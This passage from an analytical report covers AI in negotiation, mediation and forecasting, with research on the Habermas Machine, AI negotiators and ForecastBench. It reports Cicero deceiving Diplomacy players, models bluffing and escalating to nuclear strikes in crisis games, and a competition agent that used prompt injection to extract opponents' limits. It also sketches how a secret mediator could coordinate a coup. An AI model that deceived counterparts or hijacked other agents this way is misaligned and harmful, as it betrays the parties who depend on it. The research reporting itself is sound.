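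The same separability makes misuse harder to prevent. A small open-source model with a good reward model can be as persuasive as a leading system from a year or so earlier, and its owner can remove any instruction to be accurate. Governments therefore could not limit AI persuasion just by watching the few companies that train the largest models, and the rules that OpenAI and Google apply to their own products would not apply to such a system.

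## Experiments on negotiation and mediation

Unlike a persuader, a mediator can succeed without changing anyone's opinion, by finding a deal that every party already prefers to no deal. Negotiation support might therefore need less persuasive skill than risk communication does. But "negotiation support" covers everything from summarizing positions to bargaining on a government's behalf, and these tasks need very different abilities.

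### Five jobs

| Job | What the system must know about the parties | Simplest system that has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing positions | What each party has said, and where they disagree | Software that groups people by their votes |
| Searching for acceptable deals | How much each party values each issue, and which deals it would refuse | Ordinary optimisation software, if the parties state their values honestly |
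| Drafting compromise text | How each party would react to different wordings | A language model from 2022 with special training |
| Advising one side | The client's aims, and the other side's limits and likely replies | None reliably; a 2025 model produced no measurable gain |
| Bargaining as a delegate | All of the above, plus when to concede and when the other side is bluffing | Small commercial models from 2024 and 2025, in simple games |

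Jobs lower in the table generally need a more detailed model of the other side, and that model would also help someone take advantage of that side.

Summarizing requires the least of the abilities that make AI dangerous. On the online platform Pol.is, people vote on each other's short statements, and the software finds groups who vote alike and statements on which they agree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that such platforms make little use of the reasons people give. Treaty talks produce long documents rather than votes, so summarizing them requires a language model, but the model mainly has to read accurately. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, said AI could have helped to map countries' positions in the talks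 on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 193 countries and drew 55,000 comments.

### The Habermas Machine

Drafting compromise text is harder, because the system has to predict what people will accept. The best-known experiments are on Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as a "caucus mediator", which hears from each person privately and then makes a proposal to the whole group:

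1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election. The voting rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
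5. The participants rank the best candidates themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus if their statement was preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view. None of the human mediators was a professional, so the result does not show that the system would outperform an experienced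 diplomat.

Participants preferred the statements revised in response to the critiques over the originals 64% to 68% of the time. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the weight of their views rose from 29% in the original statements to 36% in the revised ones.

Taking part also changed some people's opinions, even though the researchers had trained the system only to win endorsement. In one set of groups, the share that unanimously favoured one side of the question rose from 23% to 39%. Groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, but groups that only read each other's opinions did not. The cause may therefore be caucus mediation rather than anything special about the AI.

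The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But someone who controlled such a system could slant it on purpose. If the group found several candidate statements almost equally acceptable, the controller could put forward the one they prefer. This would take no persuasive skill, and the participants would have little reason to object.

The models behind these results were weak by current standards. Both parts of the system were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, yet Tessler and colleagues found evidence that the system did better than the larger and newer Gemini 1.5 Pro given only instructions. According to the 2026 follow-up, the main reason is that the researchers had trained the predicting model on people's actual rankings of statements. The follow-up also attributes most of the system's success to the simulated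 election. This is evidence against *bundling*, since a narrow set of data improved mediation more than a large increase in general capability did. The evidence is limited because Chinchilla began with general training, and today's models may not need the extra data.

The predicting model represents people only shallowly. It predicts which paragraphs a person will like from a paragraph that the person wrote, without needing information about what the person fears or would do if the talks failed. Even so, it learns what people approve of, which makes their approval weaker evidence of quality. Tessler and colleagues warn that in large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. Bland wording in a treaty can let states sign with different interpretations and discover the disagreement later.

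Later work has questioned the aim of consensus and tried to reduce the effort required of participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion that Habermas valued. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for them. That would save time, but a representative has to answer questions its client has never considered, so it needs a much deeper model of that person than the mediator does.

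### One bargain, two kinds of help

A small bargain shows why helping both sides can take less knowledge than helping one. Suppose two states are settling two details of the treaty on training runs. They must choose the number of inspections per year, *n*, and the number of months before the rules take effect, *m*, each between 0 and 10. State A mainly wants inspections, and State B mainly wants time to prepare. The deal is worth

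*7n + 3(10 − m)* points to A, and

*3(10 − n) + 7m* points to B.

Either state will walk away from a deal worth less than 40 points.

| Deal | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference: 5 inspections, 5 months | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The mediator's deal: 10 inspections, 10 months | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| The adviser's deal for A: 10 inspections, 6 months | 82 | 42 | 124 |

Delegations that met halfway on every issue would get 50 points each. A neutral mediator can do better by asking each state which issue matters more to it. A cares more about inspections and B about delay, so the mediator gives each state what it wants on the issue it cares about more, and both get 70. The mediator can then ask each state whether it accepts, without having to learn that either state's limit is 40, so nobody can steal that number from the mediator.

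The mediator's deal already gives A all ten inspections, so an adviser to A can gain more for it only by shortening the delay. Each month removed gives A 3 points and takes 7 from B. If the adviser can work out from B's messages, record and domestic politics that B will accept as little as 40 points, it can tell A to insist on a delay of six months, which gives A 82 points and B 42. If the adviser guesses wrong and A insists on five months, B would get only 35 points, so it walks away. The adviser's value to A therefore depends on how accurately it can find B's limit, and its success lowers the two states' combined points.

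The mediator's job is this easy only if the states are honest. Suppose the mediator looks for the best deal that gives both states equal points, and A falsely claims that each inspection gains it only 4.5 points and each month of delay loses it 5.5. On those figures, the best equal deal is ten inspections and eight months of delay, which appears to give each state 56 points. In fact, A gets 76 and B gets 56. If B also tells the mirror-image lie, the mediator will recommend no inspections and no delay. That deal really gives each state 30 points, and both will reject it.

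Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* acknowledges that no design can completely remove the incentive to mislead a mediator without giving up many good deals. It suggests that systems might instead be designed so that lying rarely helps a party, or so that a party can't easily tell when lying would help. Otherwise, a mediator has to get better at spotting lies, which requires the kind of detailed model of each party that the adviser needs.

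### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared different ways of giving people the same AI help. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, where each person knew only their own values for the chips. Everyone played one game with each type of assistant, and on each turn they could use it or act alone:

- An *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could change.
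- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had already planned.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

The adviser, coach and delegate all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model. The researchers measured what share of the largest possible gain each group achieved. In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI had achieved 53.7%. Access to an adviser added 0.6 percentage points, a coach 2.6 and a delegate 8.4. Only the delegate's effect was close to statistically significant (*p* = 0.03, or 0.10 after correction for three comparisons), and even that could be chance.

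The delegates may have helped because they proposed larger and more lopsided trades than people, who tend to offer cautious one-for-one swaps that look fair. The delegates' trades left the recipients better off than other offers did, much like the mediator's deal between A and B. Advisers could recommend such trades too, but players changed about 30% of the offers their adviser recommended. Players who did not use their delegates also seemed to gain, because they received better offers from those who did, although this result was also not significant after correction.

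When the researchers asked which assistant people would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate. Governments will probably have the same preference, since few would let software commit them to a treaty. They may therefore prefer the assistant that helps them least. However, the game did not allow free conversation, so players could not bluff or argue. The delegates' apparent advantage came from finding good trades, which is a safer skill than finding an opponent's limits.

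### The MIT competition

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition, inviting 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, and met in about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. They could talk freely, and some tried to find out their opponents' limits.

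Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, which involved several issues, they also earned more points and created more value for the two sides together, mostly because they avoided deadlock. When the two sides did reach a deal, warm agents earned fewer points from it than others, while dominant agents earned more points but created less value.

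The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly, under instructions to work out its own priorities, its walk-away point and what its opponent might want, and to hide these notes. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

The agent that claimed the most value relied on *prompt injection*, an attack in which it hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then pressed them whenever they offered something worse. Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4% of the competition. Its designer worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

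This agent did what A's adviser did, but it used a hacking technique instead of insight into the other side. The attack would not work on a human diplomat. But if states send AI delegates to treaty talks, or give a shared AI mediator their confidential positions, protecting those systems will take some hacking skill, just as monitoring does.

The competition also separates propensity from capability, because every agent used the same model. Instructions alone determined whether GPT-4o-mini negotiated considerately or cheated. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) likewise describes earlier work in which prompts turned cooperative models adversarial without retraining. A government can therefore get honest behaviour from a model that is able to cheat, but the other parties have to trust whoever writes the instructions.

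### Cicero and the argument about deception

Before general-purpose models could bargain well, researchers built specialised systems for it. The most famous is Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War, make alliances in private conversations and are free to break their promises. Cicero combined a small 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a separate planner that predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game.

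Meta's researchers said they had worked to make Cicero honest, partly by training it on a "truthful" subset of human conversations. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that they succeeded. In one example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. The paper also reports broken agreements and outright lies.

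Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured deception and persuasion in two dozen games between Cicero and people. They compared what players planned, said and did, and asked the human players to mark lies. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was an AI.

These findings are compatible, because Cicero could deceive people but do so less often than human players did. Some of its broken promises are also hard to classify. Cicero wrote its messages to match the moves it was planning, so it could make a sincere promise and break it when the plan changed. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception, since it leaves the other player with a false belief. A change of plan doesn't explain the trick on England, though, if Cicero had agreed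 to it with Germany beforehand. In either case, training the dialogue model to be truthful did not make the whole system keep its promises.

Talking also contributed little to Cicero's success. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), which could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won mainly through planning, which supports the view that a system's strategic skill can be more dangerous than its conversation. Cicero's planner and dialogue model were separate, so a developer could in principle have kept the dialogue model and left out the planner.

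Separate components for writing messages and planning moves are now less common. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to choose moves in the version of Diplomacy without conversation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any general language model play the full game without special training. The same model then writes the messages and plans the moves, so a developer can't make it safer by removing one component.

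### Simulated crises

Recent evidence of bluffing comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

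The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and they reasoned about how the other side would interpret their signals. One wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

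The game made deception easy, though Payne describes it as spontaneous. The rules separated signals from actions, the models were asked to think about their opponent's beliefs, and the scenarios put rival leaders in a crisis. The results are good evidence that these models can bluff, but much weaker evidence that they would bluff as neutral mediators. Twenty-one games are also too few to establish how the models differ.

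GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of its games with one. It seemed passive in open-ended games, but when it faced defeat by a deadline it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Treaty talks often end in a rush, so a government that tested a negotiation aid only without time pressure might not know how the aid would behave in the final hours of a summit.

Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not respond sensibly to differences between opponents. An adviser with those faults would be dangerous because it would give bad advice, even if it could not manipulate anyone. More skill would make it safer in one respect, since it would be less likely to start a war by misjudging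 the other side.

### From the laboratory to rival states

Talks between rival states differ from these experiments, mostly in ways that make the AI's job harder. In the bargaining games, the researchers assigned each player's values and calculated the best possible deal, but a state may have no settled values because its ministries disagree. The people who used the Habermas Machine had little reason to lie about their opinions, whereas a delegation may lie about its limits. Trades in a chip game happen as soon as the players agree, but a treaty can fail years later if a member cheats.

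The panel that Digital Watch covered was about MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center to develop AI tools for diplomacy. The planned tools would help with research, analysis, strategy and live talks. Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, named three unsolved technical problems: the parties keep adapting to each other, they deliberately misrepresent their positions, and it is unclear what counts as success when many parties want different things. The panellists agreed that people should keep authority over decisions.

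Private mediation may also fail to build the trust that states need. Tessler and colleagues note that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that a lack of trust could undermine a policy everyone supports in principle. There seem to be no published trials of AI mediation between rival governments, so nobody knows how much this would matter.

To do all the mediation in such talks, an AI would therefore probably need to be much more capable than the experiments suggest. But governments do not need AI to do all of it, because human diplomats can judge who is lying and build trust while software summarizes documents, searches for trades and drafts text. Those tasks need only modest ability, and the delegations can check most of the results before they sign.

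### Collusion and coups

According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), automated negotiation tools "seem to be peripheral to core AI progress". They could shorten the time to very advanced AI by adding to hype and investment, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other work, but Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. The Habermas Machine fits this view because it succeeded with an old model, given data on people's preferences. However, a tool that doesn't affect the pace of AI progress could still be dangerous.

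Forethought's *Sketches* describes how tools that help groups cooperate would also help companies fix prices, criminals organise and plotters plan a coup, especially if the tools are confidential. AI companies might use them to collude against the rest of society. Forethought still expects that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm, partly because better coordination would help everyone else resist such groups.

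Software acting as a confidential mediator could help organize a coup without being able to persuade, hack or plan far ahead. Suppose ten officers would each join if at least six of the others did, but none dares to speak first. The mediator could ask each one privately and reveal the answers only if enough of them said yes. This requires only counting and keeping the answers secret, which takes almost no intelligence. The same software could help five states that would each accept a strict cap on training runs if the others did.

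If a weak model can help states find a deal, as the experiments suggest, it can also help conspirators find one, and tests for dangerous capabilities would not flag it. For this kind of misuse, the level of capability that makes a model dangerous may be as low as the level that makes it useful. Diplomats also may not be the first to benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using automated negotiation with its suppliers in 2022, while MOVE 37 was still seeking partners for its tools in 2026.

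Safeguards for these tools therefore have to address who uses them and for what, since making the model less capable would not help. Treaty negotiators need to keep their positions secret but can usually admit that they are negotiating, whereas conspirators can't. A public register of who uses a confidential mediator, and on what subject, would do negotiators little harm and deter many conspirators from using the service, though it would not stop those who run their own mediator.

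## Forecasting tournaments and specially trained forecasters

Forecasting is the governance-support task with the clearest evidence about how well AI performs and how much general capability it requires, because researchers can check forecasts against what happened. Most of that evidence comes from tournaments, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for the same future events.

### How forecasts are scored

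The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% chance that a rival government will limit mineral exports within the year. If it does, the score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225. If it doesn't, the score is (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Organisers average the scores over many questions because a single outcome can make a poor forecast look good.

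The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *t* and the forecaster announces *p*, the expected score is

*t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)².

The first term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. The second term is zero only when *p* equals *t*, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 35% can't expect to gain by reporting any other number.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares two forecasters with a logarithmic score, 100 × ln(*p*₁/*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities they gave to what happened. A score of −20 means the first forecaster gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the second, and a score of −1 means about 1% less.

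### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the public and with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster who gave the correct answer a 68% probability on every yes-or-no question would score about 0.10, and one who gave it 72% would score about 0.08. In the year to October 2025, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd.

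By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before.

However, the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the newest models and those superforecasters have no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the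 institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out another weakness in the market questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. Of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This weakness matters for governance work because there is no betting market on most of what a foreign ministry wants to know.

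In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same 99 questions, without showing the bots the professionals' answers. Metaculus reported that the bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover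 only about the next four months.

AI forecasters are already useful for questions like these. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the startup FutureSearch offers an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

### What the winners owe to general models

A couple of thousand dollars would not pay to train a leading language model, so Liang must have built on someone else's. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI superforecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold that leads it through a long research process. Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

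Both parts seem to matter. Metaculus entered 65 simple bots that shared a prompt but mostly used different models. In eight pairs of these bots, one bot's model used more reasoning than the other's, and that bot won every time. The top ten outside competitors who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for their final forecasts. Use of GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.42 with a bot's score, the highest of the 33 features in Metaculus's survey analysis, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

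Scaffolds, the software built around a model, have become more important, though. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in mid-2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Hobbyists built seven of that season's top ten bots. Anyone can rent the same model, so entrants compete mainly on how well their software does research.

Shevlane and colleagues' list counts success in forecasting competitions as a sign of skill at political strategy, and by that standard AI systems now have the skill. Toby Shevlane later co-founded Mantic, a forecasting startup. But a system can win such a competition without being much of a strategist. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI judgement is generally worse than people's and that AI's advantage comes from doing a week's research in half an hour.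 Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. Reading that much helps a ministry a great deal, but it is only modestly useful to someone trying to seize power.

A forecaster built by putting a leading model inside a scaffold keeps the model's skill at hacking and persuasion, so its forecasting skill still comes bundled with dangerous abilities.

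### Small models trained on resolved questions

Some researchers have instead trained small models specifically to forecast. They give the model a question whose answer is already known, along with news from before the event, and it reasons before giving a probability. Software then scores the forecast and adjusts the model to make high-scoring reasoning more likely, a process called reinforcement learning. The Brier score suits this training well because the model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

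*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and on synthetic questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that there were over 110,000 training questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated its questions automatically from news articles and asked for a written answer rather than yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used even smaller models and rewarded them for matching market prices. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search the web during training, so it learned to gather evidence as well as weigh it.

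| Study | Model size (parameters) | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | Polymarket and synthetic | Matched or beat OpenAI's o1, with much better calibration |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | Generated from news | Matched much larger commercial models |
| *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* | 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 512 Polymarket markets | −0.48 to −0.30, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closer to 0 is better) |
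| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active at a time | Over 2,100 from Polymarket | 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better) |

In the third study, models of all sizes ended up with the same score, within the noise, even though the smallest started out much worse than the others. However, the score measures agreement with the market rather than with events, and only the small models had been trained on that target.

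The lead in the last row is tiny. If two models' scores typically differed by 0.1 on a single question, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.006 over the study's 265 test questions, three times the lead Afifi and colleagues found. Their better-supported finding is that the small model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly 5% of the cost.

All of these tests use past questions, so the answers can leak. A model may have read about an event in its initial training, or a search may return a page written after the event. Afifi and colleagues filtered their search results by date in several layers, and Chandak and colleagues used a stored collection of news instead of the live web. Neither precaution removes what a model already knows, so the test events must also have happened after its training data ends. In the market-price study, another AI product summarized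 the news for the models, and a summary that mentioned the betting odds would have revealed the answer.

Live tournaments avoid the problem, since nobody knows the answers yet. Lightning Rod Labs, the company where Turtel works, claims that its small model Foresight-V4 runs on a single graphics processor and forecasts almost as well as superforecasters. It has entered the model in ForecastBench, which will be a better test than the company's own. Three entries from Torchcast, which combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, were at the top of ForecastBench's preliminary table in July 2026.

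### How narrow the small models are

These forecasters are less narrow than a chess program. Each began as a general language model, and it needs that background to know what a central bank does or why a minister might resign. The training shows that the background can be fairly modest. A model that runs on one processor will probably be much worse at hacking than the leading models, so a ministry that uses one avoids most of the bundling problem by keeping general capability low.

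Forecast training also seems to supply calibration that general progress in AI does not. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, those with more knowledge were barely better calibrated. Turtel and colleagues improved calibration a great deal by training for it directly, and Chandak and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to unrelated benchmarks, as a government would want. No published study appears to have tested whether forecast training also makes a model better at persuasion or planning.

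Small models may still depend on large ones for evidence. Afifi and colleagues reduced that dependence by training their model to do its own searches. This also made it more of an agent, since it now decides what to look up and when to stop, but the danger is slight if it can only read what it finds.

### What governments would ask

Metaculus's examples of typical tournament questions are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. The questions are precise and resolve within months, and the answers are public.

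Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools that governments and other organisations might want instead. One would turn a vague question into several precise ones and return probabilities as easily as a web search. Another would simulate how each party might respond to a proposed policy, running the scenario hundreds of times and reporting where small changes made a large difference. A third would use public records to infer what the people in a news story wanted and what they were hiding.

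Tournaments test only the first of these directly. Forethought notes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that past frequencies are least helpful for some of the most important questions. Metaculus reminds its bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sound advice for a tournament in which 67% of yes-or-no questions resolve to "no", but a government most needs a forecaster when the status quo is about to break down.

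Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to test. Suppose a certain kind of crisis has a 1% chance of leading to war, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, and it would take about 1,600 such crises to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. A logarithmic score would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty after the first war, but that would be too late to help prevent it.

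A treaty on training runs would depend on forecasts about AI itself, and these have a poor record so far. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics.

Forecasts about a rival's secret plans also cannot be scored if the answer never becomes public. A rival that knows the forecaster reads official statements and trade figures can publish misleading ones. Forethought expects automated analysis of public information to encourage this kind of selective disclosure, and warns that such analysis would be most valuable where the most is hidden.

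### Forecasting what an action would do

Even an accurate probability may not help anyone decide. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether their choices would change it, and recommend asking for conditional forecasts instead.

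FutureSearch already sells conditional forecasts. According to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its system forecasts the cases with and without the condition together, so that the two answers are consistent. There is less evidence that such forecasts are accurate. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its author consulted forecasting experts, who thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

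One obstacle to testing forecasts of a policy's effects is that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) estimates this with a statistical model. Its 40 questions concern five rule changes to a fact-checking scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo, and ask whether an activity rose, fell or stayed within 20% of what the model predicts would have happened without the change. The same approach could test forecasts about export controls or inspections, but the answers would be only as reliable as the model.

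Researchers can avoid this obstacle in a simulated world. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations trade, fight and make alliances. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let it continue. They tested such changes only in small demonstrations, but the simulation also revealed a weakness in ordinary forecasts. A related analysis that they cite found that a model underestimated the risk of low treasuries. On the longest-range questions, treasuries fell below the levels that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below about half the time.

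### Good forecasts and good advice

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study using the same game, with eleven language models and 475 simulated worlds. It tested three skills separately: forecasting how a game would develop, inferring hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilization was, and predicting the effects of a change.

The skills often came apart. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities such as treasuries and armies, but it ranked civilizations by their hidden traits no better than chance. Most models could predict the direction of an effect better than chance, yet nearly all were poor at predicting its size. The measure of size was

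1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

If a gift of gold leads to two extra cities and a model predicts five extra, the model scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. A model that ignored the gift would score 0. On the main set of worlds, all eleven models scored below 0. They overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for a meaningless edit as for a real one. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual of the game's rules scored 0.13, better than any model on its own, so some of the weakness comes from not knowing how the game works.

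The researchers then had four of the models advise an AI player and measured how much better its plans were with the advice than when it reviewed its own work. The percentages in the table show how far each model got from a simple baseline towards the estimated best possible score.

| Adviser | Forecasting | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting effects | Gain from its advice (game points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
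| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Of the four advisers, the best forecaster gave the worst advice. In these figures, the gain from advice had a correlation of about −0.2 with forecasting and 0.98 with inferring hidden facts, although four advisers are far too few to establish either relationship. Kimi K3's help also had a positive average effect in a separate experiment over 150 turns. Correcting the player's misjudgments may have mattered. In one case, the player had treated a possible defeat as certain. Claude Opus 5 corrected this and had the player spend its remaining gold on one well-defended position, which saved two cities.

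The game differs greatly from international politics because its civilizations follow fixed rules and do not change their behaviour to mislead a forecaster. Still, this is the most direct test so far of the step from forecasting to planning. It suggests that the step is harder than expected-value arithmetic implies, because the arithmetic requires accurate estimates of the effects of actions, which these models mostly lacked.

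A model can forecast well in tournaments without planning well, so models can probably help with routine governance questions at well below the level of ability that would make them dangerous. But a government choosing between inspection rules needs the skills that the models lacked, and so does an aggressor choosing where to attack. If developers train models to infer what rivals want and predict the effects of actions, as Li and colleagues recommend, the same training will make strategic forecasters both more useful and more dangerous.

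Governments have started to buy AI forecasting. Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the same article, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky worries that Russia or China may have better systems. A forecasting advantage is dangerous mainly when one side has it and the others don't. Forethought fears that the richest users could buy the best foresight and outmanoeuvre everyone else with it, and it thinks these tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. A treaty secretariat could give all five states the same forecaster, but each state would still have its own secret information to feed into it.

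## Deployed cyber systems and the monitoring of agreements

The purpose of monitoring is to find out what a rival is doing in secret, which a forecaster can only estimate. Monitoring covers several jobs, most of which involve no hacking. But it is the only governance-support task that seems to call for any, and OpenAI has already placed a model at its Critical level for that ability.

### Six jobs

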